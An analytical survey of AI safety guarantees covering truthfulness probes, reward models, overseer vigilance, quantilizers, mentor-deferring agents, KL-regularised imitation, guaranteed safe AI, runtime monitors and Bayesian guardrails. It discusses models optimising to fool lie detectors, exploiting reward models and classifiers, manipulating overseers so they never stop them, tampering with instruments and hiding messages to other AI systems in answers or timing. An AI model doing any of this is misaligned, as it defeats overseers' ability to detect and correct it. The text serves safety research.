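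Much of the relevant evidence about truthfulness comes from probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Probes often fail on material unlike their training data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe on each of several tasks and found that it generally failed on the others. Most pairs of probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the model's activity.

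*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found more transfer. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but they did poorly on sycophantic lies and on a test in which the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Under that prompt the user expects a false statement, so the test separates what is true from what the user wants to hear, which is the distinction an overseer most needs. Similarly, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that one probe trained on bare factual statements can do poorly when those statements appear in a chat.

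The information can still be present when a probe fails. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on all the kinds of material together did about as well on each as the best single probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case where a probe failed although the truth was perfectly recoverable from the same internal activity. It also cites work suggesting that a change of context rotates and rescales the direction that represents truth without destroying it. Because broader training data restored much of the lost performance, these results support Nayebi's earlier view that the remaining problem is data coverage.

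Coverage is harder to get when the assistant is optimising against the score. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also cites findings that training a model with rewards for deception can degrade probes, and that a change of style alone can reduce a probe's accuracy to chance. An assistant that earns α₃ for seeming truthful will drift towards whatever the detector accepts. Developers can add outputs that fool the detector to the training data, but further optimisation may find others.

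Reward models have similar problems. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that as a model trains, its answers become less like the data that the reward model learned from, which can make the scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that combining several reward models improves robustness but leaves blind spots that a model can exploit.

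Average accuracy can also hide inconsistency. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge from images whether a robot has done its task, and found that some were accurate on average but changed their verdicts when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. On one measure of inconsistency, where lower is better, GPT-5.1 scored 0.153 when only individual words changed and 0.300 when the wording shifted between the action and its goal. A model built for the purpose scored 0.034 on the first of these tests.

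A learned score need not get worse on new material. *SoliReward* (2025) trained a reward model to judge generated videos and tested it on videos from leading generators outside its training distribution. Its accuracy in judging physical plausibility and deformation was 78.5 per cent on familiar videos and 80.1 per cent on the new ones. But it was still wrong about one time in five, and this comparison didn't test it against a video generator trained to exploit it.

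These figures measure accuracy on videos and factual statements, which isn't the quantity in Theorem 2, so they can't give a failure probability for Nayebi's assistant. But they make it very unlikely that today's scores meet a uniform error bound of any useful size, and they give little reason to expect only one mistake in 2,900 under optimisation. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, a talk on putting the theory into practice, Nayebi (2025) lists as an open question whether developers can collect enough data to learn the scores reliably. If that question is open, the problem shouldn't be called "ordinary", even if the methods for attacking it are ordinary.

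Separate scores have an advantage over a single one. If a chatbot's only reward is a general rating and it starts to deceive people, the rating may not reflect this. With five scores, developers can test the truthfulness score against known lies and the switch score by pressing the switch, and replace whichever fails. Nayebi argues that failure probabilities can now be quantified, and that whether they are acceptable depends on where the system is used. But they can be quantified only if someone can measure the error terms in the theorem. Developers can estimate the average error on the assistant's current behaviour, which Nayebi wants to monitor while the system runs, but no amount of sampling can establish a uniform bound over all histories.

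He also proposes repeated safety audits over short periods, partly because of a proof that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave. The audit in the earlier version's appendix is far too lenient for this purpose, because it reports "safe" whenever the estimated chance of a violation within the period is below one quarter.

### An overseer who always catches mistakes

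Theorem 1 shows that the assistant asks for approval, but asking doesn't by itself benefit the human. Nayebi gives an example in which an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The human gets −2 even though the assistant is perfectly corrigible.

To prove that people benefit, he adds two premises from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). The overseer must be vigilant, meaning that she orders a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the assistant continue is worse on average than stopping it. The assistant must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down leaves her no worse off on average than a neutral outcome. Without the second premise, an assistant could make itself indispensable, and then even a vigilant overseer would have no reason to stop it. Carey and Everitt proved that an obedient, cautious agent with a vigilant overseer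 has an expected value of at least zero.

In their version, the agent must ensure that the human is vigilant. One of their examples is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop. Such a chatbot fails their test even if it obeys every instruction. Nayebi instead assumes that the overseer is vigilant, which turns a requirement on the agent into an assumption about the human. The truthfulness score makes that assumption more plausible, because the assistant will not tell her outright lies. But once the assistant has met the safety requirements, it picks the true message with the best expected task score, given how she is likely to answer. If the learned task score is wrong, the assistant will use true statements to win her approval for the wrong things. Nayebi expects the impact penalty to block misleading statements that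 lead to irreversible outcomes, so the overseer's protection depends on the fourth score.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance is demanding. Its definition refers to the human's true utility function, so a machine that had to guarantee vigilance would need to know that function, and could then maximise it without waiting for instructions. A person can be vigilant without anyone writing down her utility function, because she can refuse whenever she is in doubt. An overseer who refuses everything counts as perfectly vigilant, though the assistant becomes less useful the more she refuses.

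In a single round, an occasional lapse is not a disaster for the theorem. If she wrongly approves a bad action with probability q, the expected loss is at most about qB. For many rounds, though, the paper's guarantee of benefit fails even without lapses. Let g be the lowest expected task score in any round where the assistant behaves safely. Nayebi says that his bound is informative when g is at least B. But B is the highest task score possible, so g can never exceed it. If g equals B, every safe round is already perfect, and the error that the bound allows is

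(g − B) × (a positive number) = 0.

If g is below B, the bound doesn't guarantee any benefit, even with exact scores and perfect planning, because the proof compares the assistant with shutdown as though shutdown might always be worth B. A vigilant overseer stops the assistant whenever shutdown is better, so a proof that compared the two round by round probably wouldn't need this condition on g.

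A busy assistant that asks before every action is impossible to supervise and makes a poor product, so Nayebi's practical plan includes a classifier for actions that need no approval. This is sensible engineering, but each of those actions counts as a failure under the theorem. The classifier is also another learned component, and when it wrongly exempts an action, the overseer doesn't get to review it.

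Carey and Everitt considered a more ambitious way to save her time, in which the agent infers when she would want it to stop. They proved that a cautious agent of this kind also has an expected value of at least zero. But it can achieve this while manipulating her and ignoring her instructions, as long as it has correctly inferred what she wants. If she wants the agent to obey her, it may fail her completely.

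## Staying close to a trusted demonstrator

Nayebi's assistant depends on accurate scores for everything its designers consider unsafe. Some guarantees avoid the need for such scores by relying on a source of behaviour that people already trust, such as a careful worker. The theorem then limits how much more harm the agent can do than the worker would, without anyone having to write down what the worker avoids or why.

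### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent of this kind called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser of expected utility. The designer picks a base distribution D over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random, in proportion to D, from the best fraction q. If q is 1, it imitates D. As q shrinks, it approaches an ordinary maximiser that can use only the actions D allows.

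If q is 0.01, no action becomes more than 100 times likelier than it was under D. In general, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) for an action a is at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the probability that a causes a disaster. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

So the expected cost is at most 1/q times its value under D. This is the coverage argument again, with C = 1/q, but here the designer sets C in advance. She doesn't need to know the cost, because the bound holds for every non-negative cost. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way.

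Suppose each of the person's actions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. With q = 0.01, each of the quantilizer's actions has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Over ten thousand independent actions, the person has about a 1 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster, while the quantilizer's chance could be as high as 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 per cent.

The designer accepts this risk to get better results than the person would. If the usefulness of the person's actions follows a normal distribution, the exchange looks like this:

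| q | Average gain in usefulness, in standard deviations | Limit on disasters per action | Limit over 10,000 independent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |

Each further tenfold cut in q adds less usefulness than the last and multiplies the limit on disasters by ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens q to a knob that seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. The limits in the table are worst cases, which the agent reaches only if all the disasters are among the actions its utility function ranks highest. A flawed utility function could well rank them there. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that reduces cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal disease.

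The proof assumes that the cost is never negative, and the bound is weaker without this assumption. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the true value of an action into the part the utility function measures and a part it leaves out. Suppose the omitted part averages −k under D. If the omitted part is never positive, the quantilizer loses at most k/q. If it can be as high as b, the limit rises to k/q + (1 − q)b/q.

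Suppose a clinic ranks a doctor's appointments by how quickly they end. In 99 appointments out of 100, she does one unit of good that the clinic doesn't measure. In the quickest one, she misses something and does 99 units of harm. Her unmeasured effects average zero, so k is 0 and she looks harmless. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 copies only her quickest appointments and does 99 units of harm every time. A demonstrator's harms therefore have to be rare, even if her good deeds outweigh them. Carey proved that if the unmeasured good has no upper limit, exact imitation may be the only strategy with any guarantee.

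Carey also tested quantilizers on recordings of people playing three games, with a reward that was easy to exploit. In all three games, the quantilizers did better than agents that simply optimised this reward. They clearly beat plain imitation in a game with a hopping robot, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was video pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied in theory. The agents had to learn from samples of human play, and the best 1 per cent of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four games.

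### Plans with many steps

The risk grows faster when a disaster takes several steps, each harmless by itself. Suppose that emptying a company's bank account takes five particular steps, and that an employee would take each with probability 1/100, independently of the others. She would complete all five once in ten billion times. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 can take all five with certainty if its utility function ranks them highest, which multiplies the risk by 100⁵, or ten billion, instead of by 100.

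The designer can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans. The factor of 100 then applies only once, and the agent empties the account at most once in a hundred million times. But the agent also selects only once, which reduces its gain. For a plan of 100 independent steps with normally distributed results, choosing from the best 1 per cent of whole plans brings a tenth of the gain from choosing from the best 1 per cent at every step.

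MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to multi-step problems and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes costs are independent. The result may not cover harm from a combination of steps.

A quantilizer might also build another agent, and *Embedded Agency* points out that it has no special reason to make that agent a quantilizer too. MIRI's answer was that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. This was more convincing in 2015 than it is now, when many programmers hand work to AI agents every day.

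### Asking a mentor

Trial and error doesn't help an agent whose first mistake is permanent. Suppose one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One solution is to let the agent ask someone who knows which action is safe.

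Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that sometimes defers to a trusted mentor. It starts with a list of possible world models and a prior probability for each. At every step it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, and judges each policy by its lowest expected reward across those models. It lets the mentor choose the action if following the mentor looks sufficiently better than its own best policy, or if every policy has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

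Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, within a broad class of events that a computer could detect. Imagine a second world model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Let w be the prior probability of the true model, and c the second model's prior probability divided by w. The probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor does is at most

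(1 − β)/(c·w).

In the proof, no observation can distinguish the two models before E happens, so the ratio c stays the same until then. If β is high enough, the second model is always among those the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor choose.

The result is striking because nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even think of it. But β has to be extremely high. Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit in a model's program, and describing E takes 50 bits, about as much as six characters of text. Then c is about 10⁻¹⁵. Even if w is close to 1, keeping the chance of failure below 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be at most about 10⁻¹⁷. Cohen and Hutter suggest that experience under the mentor can raise w in practice. But it can't raise c, for the same reason that the proof works.

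An agent this pessimistic takes very far-fetched possibilities seriously, so it may need to keep asking the mentor for a long time. Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of asking goes to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but they did not prove how soon either happens. They also assume realizability, meaning that the agent's lists include both the true world model and the mentor's policy. Their agent is intractable except with very simple sets of models.

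Reading "no unprecedented event" as "no catastrophe" requires assuming that the mentor is safe, which the theorem itself doesn't assume. If the mentor causes an event even once, the theorem no longer protects against it, so a single lapse matters more here than it does for a quantilizer. The theorem applies equally to good events, which makes the agent reluctant to do anything beneficial for the first time. The agent can still outdo its mentor by repeating her better choices. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to favour the first.

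*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) improves on the performance guarantee. Its agent has several mentors, and the agent's total shortfall in reward against the best mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps. The agent's own policy doesn't trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so. The paper leaves computable approximations and a way to prevent unsafe successor agents for future work.

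### How far advice carries over

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the prior over world models with an assumption about similarity: if the agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is lower than the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

They proved that this premise isn't enough. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and the agent can't infer which from other sections. With L = 1, a wrong action causes a catastrophe about once in 40,000 times on average. The agent faces a million random situations and asks the mentor about 1,000 of them. It knows the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the others, so it makes about 450,000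 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm, but before taking an action, it asks for help if its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. The algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity premise ensures that each one is small. As the number of steps grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking for help both go to zero.

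The 2025 follow-up proves that such an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, even when actions have irreversible effects. The bad news is how slowly it becomes independent. Over T steps, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring other factors, this gives:

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
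|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues say that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and that starting with recorded data could improve them considerably.

The agent must also measure perfectly how familiar a situation is. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which normally carry similar risks. If the danger jumps at 3 mm, a good measure of distance has to place them far apart, so it must already reflect some medical knowledge. They argue that recognising unfamiliar situations is easier than fully describing what makes situations alike. That is plausible, but they also call perfect detection of unfamiliar situations a major open problem.

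Their guarantees compare the agent with the mentor, so a reckless mentor makes the guarantees worthless. They recommend a mentor who is "almost always safe" and say that, where no such person exists, it may be better not to use AI at all. A capable mentor can also be too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can abstain instead of asking and already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. This helps only where abstaining is safe, so the problem of the car on the motorway remains.

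### An imitation of a trusted person

Developers use a related idea when they train language models. They begin with a base model that has learned to predict human text, then train it to earn reward while penalising it for departing from the base model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/β(a)),

where π is the new policy and β now stands for the base policy. If β gives a bad action probability zero, π must avoid it completely to keep the divergence finite. The penalty is looser than a quantilizer's limit, because it restricts the average of the log ratio and not the ratio itself. A quantilizer's divergence from its base distribution is at most log(1/q), or about 4.6 for q = 0.01.

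Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that the base model only imitates the people developers trust. Suppose a person never deletes a customer's records, but her imitator does so one time in a thousand. Training an imitator minimizes KL(person‖imitator), which here is only about 0.001. If a new policy copies the imitator exactly, KL(policy‖imitator) is zero, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite because the policy sometimes does what she never would.

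They then prove that an ideal imitator has this weakness too. The imitator uses Bayesian reasoning and considers every computable hypothesis about the person, giving shorter programs more weight. One hypothesis is that she behaves normally until some event E, and from then on does whatever maximises the agent's reward. Until E happens, her behaviour is no evidence against this. If E and the reward are simple to describe, the imitator keeps giving the hypothesis substantial probability, so the agent can behave that way while diverging little from the imitator. Cohen and Hutter's agent was cautious because of a hypothesis that nobody could rule out, but here such a hypothesis lets the agent maximise its reward.

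More data about the person barely helps. As the data accumulates, the simplest event that has never happened becomes harder to describe, but this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned more reward the more positive an automatic classifier judged the student's replies to be. The agent's behaviour could diverge from Mixtral's by a total of 10 or 20 over a whole conversation. The agent learned to say little or nothing because the student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Starting this pattern used up much of the allowed divergence, but continuing it used almost none.

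With a divergence of 10, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teaching above the agents' about 85 per cent of the time for the smaller allowance and 89 per cent for the larger. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total allowance, so a low average divergence per word can be misleading.

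The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour unlike a person's, but it doesn't test the whole theorem. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and silence would be a simple behaviour even if it earned no reward.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person gives it. If one plausible hypothesis is that she would never delete the records, the imitator gives deletion a probability of zero. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take an action. A policy's divergence from the person is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator.

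This repairs the argument, but it assumes realizability and relies on help. Cohen and colleagues could not test it, because they knew of no practical way to approximate such an imitator. They also accept that it would limit how far an AI system could surpass people.

### Checking the demonstrator

A demonstrator's safety is usually easier to check than an optimiser's. The demonstrator, whether a person or an existing system, has a record and isn't searching for actions that an imperfect utility function overrates. The record also makes a guarantee easier to interpret. Marklund and colleagues object that theorems comparing an agent with the best possible one can't distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one. If a hospital knows how often its surgeons cause serious harm, it can use a guarantee that an agent will do so at most ten times as often.

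Obtaining that figure can take a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that a demonstrator causes a disaster at most once in a million actions, an examiner has to see about three million actions without one. Collecting that many is feasible for card payments but not for decisions in a national emergency. The record must also come from conditions like those the agent will face, but the agent may get into situations that the demonstrator would have avoided.

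The larger problem is that people often want AI to do what no demonstrator can. Suppose an engineer has a one in a billion chance of coming up with a certain design, and we want a quantilizer to produce it reliably. Its q must then be at most one in a billion. If one in a million of her designs is disastrous, the bound on the quantilizer's disaster rate is at least 1,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

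## Guaranteed safe AI and the accuracy of the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, whose guarantees don't depend on a trusted demonstrator. An AI system may suggest any plan, however novel, but the plan takes effect only if a proof, or at least a reliable bound on the risk, shows it is acceptable.

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The definition also requires the specification to reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation, and the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. This last requirement is the hardest to meet, because the verifier can't detect an effect that the model leaves out.

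Nobody has to understand the AI system itself, which is an advantage. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), pointed out that even a neural network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with chess, whose rules are much simpler than any policy that plays it well. Similarly, people may find it easier to write a world model they can inspect than to understand the inside of a capable system.

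They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if somebody managed to build it. These are some of the levels:

| World model (0 to 5) | Specification (0 to 7) | Verifier (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| 1: a black-box simulator that learned from data | 2: rules in plain language that a black-box AI interprets | 1: ad hoc tests |
| 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
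| 4: models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure |
| 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in every situation | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A high grade in one column doesn't make up for a low grade in another. For example, a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model proves facts about a simulator that nobody understands. The top levels of the columns also differ greatly in difficulty. Mathematicians already write proofs of the kind that level 10 verification calls for, whereas a level 7 specification would be a complete account of human values.

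### Three specifications for a DNA synthesiser

One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Medical researchers need such DNA, but somebody could also order the parts of a dangerous virus. The specification must require the system to reject anything that could help produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical and to accept sequences that benefit people. The world model must describe how molecular structures relate to disease. The verifier must then show that, according to this model, the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a conservative limit.

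Critics doubt that anyone can build the required world model. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or society, or enough data about the starting state of the parts of the world that matter. He argued that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would take a molecular simulation of an entire human body. Hatfield-Dodds said a similar proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues themselves accept that a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

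In their replies, Ammann and Omohundro keep the machine but change the specification. Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that to guarantee a virus can't infect people, it is enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair would let the virus in. This doesn't require predicting the course of an illness. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's reply, says that he and Tegmark never wanted the machine to judge which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else.

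| Specification | What somebody must know | What else it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Make nothing harmful | everything a sequence could do to people | nothing |
| Make nothing that could let a virus into a human cell | how viral proteins interact with the surface of human cells | some gene therapies |
| Make only what is on the list | how the machine works | everything the board hasn't approved |

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right about the first row. The second row needs far less biology, but it doesn't cover poisons or viruses that attack crops, and Ammann says her full plan, which includes a stock of antibodies against each suspicious protein, is too hard at present. An inspector can check the premise of the third row, as with the locked fence around a robot arm. But it leaves the biological judgments to the board, which can make mistakes, and it covers only what comes out of the machine,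 so a customer could still join approved pieces into something the board would have refused.

I think this is the right way to understand the whole dispute. A designer can nearly always make the world model easier to check by requiring less safety or accepting a less useful system.

### Models that only bound the truth

Hatfield-Dodds has a more general objection. He distinguishes the property people care about, the specification meant to ensure it, the implementation, and reality. A designer might want a car that never hits anybody and specify that it stay two metres from any pedestrian it detects. Even with a correct implementation, the car could hit a pedestrian because its brakes are wet. He said that advocates of the three-part framework haven't solved the problem but have "just moved it around a bit". Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander's software. Engineers proved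 that the program was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the program.

Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as its predictions are true. A model might predict only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without giving the exact temperature. Such a model also needs less data about the starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way. The model would include a range of things a person might do, and the verifier would check the system against all of them.

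A simple calculation shows what this costs. Suppose a car drives at speed v past a pedestrian who stands g metres from its path and can move at speed u. He needs g/u seconds to reach the path, and the car covers vg/u metres in that time. If the car is closer than that when he sets off, it gets past before he arrives. If it is further away, it must be able to stop, which takes v²/(2a) metres when it brakes at a metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time and the length of the car, a collision is impossible if v²/(2a) ≤ vg/u, or

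v ≤ 2ag/u.

Suppose the gap is 2 metres and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the model's maximum pedestrian speed is walking pace, 1.5 metres per second, the car may drive at 58 km/h, but a child running after a ball can exceed that maximum. A maximum of 8 metres per second, a sprint, covers nearly everyone, but the car then has to slow to 11 km/h beside every occupied pavement.

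In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". That is too harsh for models of brakes and temperatures, where engineers have good limits on what can happen. It is much closer to the truth for models of people, because very few actions can be proven safe under a model that allows for everything people might do.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for a world model that is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so 99 per cent confidence over an hour requires ε to be below about one in 3.6 million. This rate must also hold in the situations the system brings about. An AI system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find plans that pass only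 because the model is wrong, just as an agent that maximises a learned score finds the histories where the score is too high.

They also argue that good enough models must be possible. The most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require an accurate model of the world. But a safety proof needs a model that covers every route an attacker could take, whereas the attacker needs to model only one that works. The AI system's own model may also be in a form that nobody can audit. Their better argument is that critics can see what to attack when a model is written down, as with any written premise.

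### A monitor and a backup

A designer can also prepare for the model to fail. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs and handing over to a trustworthy backup when observations stop matching the model. Ammann describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture. The main controller can be any AI system, and the backup is simple and cautious. A monitor lets the main controller continue only while the backup could still bring the system to safety.

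Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second and its backup controller only brakes, at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. A fallen tree lies 100 metres ahead, and the car covers 15 metres in each step. One more step would leave 85 metres, which is enough to stop, but two would leave only 70. So the main controller gets one more step, and then the backup stops the car 10 metres short of the tree.

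Dickson expected guarantees to cover only short periods. This check looks only two steps ahead, but the monitor repeats it at every step, so the car remains able to stop for as long as it drives. The proof needs no premise about the main controller, but it does need premises about the sensors, the brakes and the road. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 450 metres to stop, and a monitor that assumes 75 metres will hand over control far too late.

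Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless "if you believed that we had a guarantee". But monitoring is compatible with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor tests one of its conditions. The main limit of monitoring is that some harms give no warning or have no remedy. For example, a backup controller can't withdraw a recipe for a virus once somebody has read it.

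A dangerous system might also hide something in a correct answer, such as a message to another AI system. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If instead 1,000 plans would pass, its choice among them can convey about ten bits, so a thousand such answers could carry a hidden page of text. One commenter asked how much valuable work has only one correct answer, and another pointed out that the time a system takes to answer can also carry information.

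Ammann recommends the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. The objections about incomplete rules and missing data mostly don't apply in those fields, but they still hold elsewhere. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary.

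Omohundro answers that engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible, instead of trying to prove things about existing ones. Chip makers already do this when they follow design rules that make a chip's behaviour predictable. He would put a gatekeeper between the AI system and anything dangerous that checks a proof before each action. This is convincing for a DNA synthesiser or a power station. It helps less when the danger is that an AI system talks someone into something, because engineers can't redesign people to make their responses predictable.

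### Many theories at once

If nobody can be sure of one world model, the verifier could use many. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the committee always follows its most pessimistic member, it never underestimates the risk of harm from an action, whereas in a vote the other members could outvote the one who is right. The paper's method drops the theories that fit the data too badly, then follows the most pessimistic of the rest.

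Let w be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the chance of failure that the designer will accept. The argument has three steps:

1. The reciprocal of the true theory's probability never rises on average as data arrive. Someone who makes fair bets has at most a one per cent chance of ever multiplying her money by 100, and for the same reason, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δw is at most δ.
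2. The method ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those above it. The combined probability can't exceed 1, so every theory with a probability of at least α stays.
3. If α is less than δw, the true theory therefore stays throughout, with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest risk that any remaining theory predicts is then at least the true risk.

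The system blocks an action when this highest risk exceeds a threshold. The result holds even when the data come from the system's own changing behaviour.

The committee also helps prevent tampering. Suppose one theory defines harm by what happens to people and another by what the instruments record. The two predict the same data until somebody interferes with the instruments, so both stay on the committee if α is small enough. If the true theory classifies interference as harm, the system can avoid interfering even the first time.

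Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten levers, each with an unknown average payout, where too large a payout causes an explosion and ends the game. There were 1,024 possible theories of the payouts, all equally likely at the start. For 99 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.01/1,024, or about one in 100,000, and the theorem gives no guarantee when α is above 1/1,024. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was near 0, but when α was near 1 it blocked few and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions.

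There are more than 1,024 candidate theories of the real world. If the true one takes 100 bits to describe and each bit halves its prior, w is about 10⁻³⁰, and any theory with a probability above 10⁻³² can block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution among their open problems, along with the amount of computation needed to calculate the probabilities and the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in a neural network that estimates them.

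The theorem also fails if w is zero, which happens when the true model isn't on the list. If none of the listed models accounts for ice, the method will underestimate the risk of driving in winter, even if it relies on the most pessimistic one. The method therefore still depends on realizability, the assumption that some model on the list is right. This is easier to satisfy than the assumption that a particular model is right, but just as hard to check.

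### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a non-profit developing Scientist AI, a system that is trained only to estimate probabilities and is meant to serve as a guardrail for other systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two safeguards against hidden goals. First, the training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

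Training might still happen to produce a predictor that systematically plays down some harm. The main theorem limits the probability of this:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If the predictor's parameters are set at random, the resulting predictors can be grouped by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. The inequality follows because the dangerous share of each group after training is at most C × R, regardless of which groups training makes more likely.

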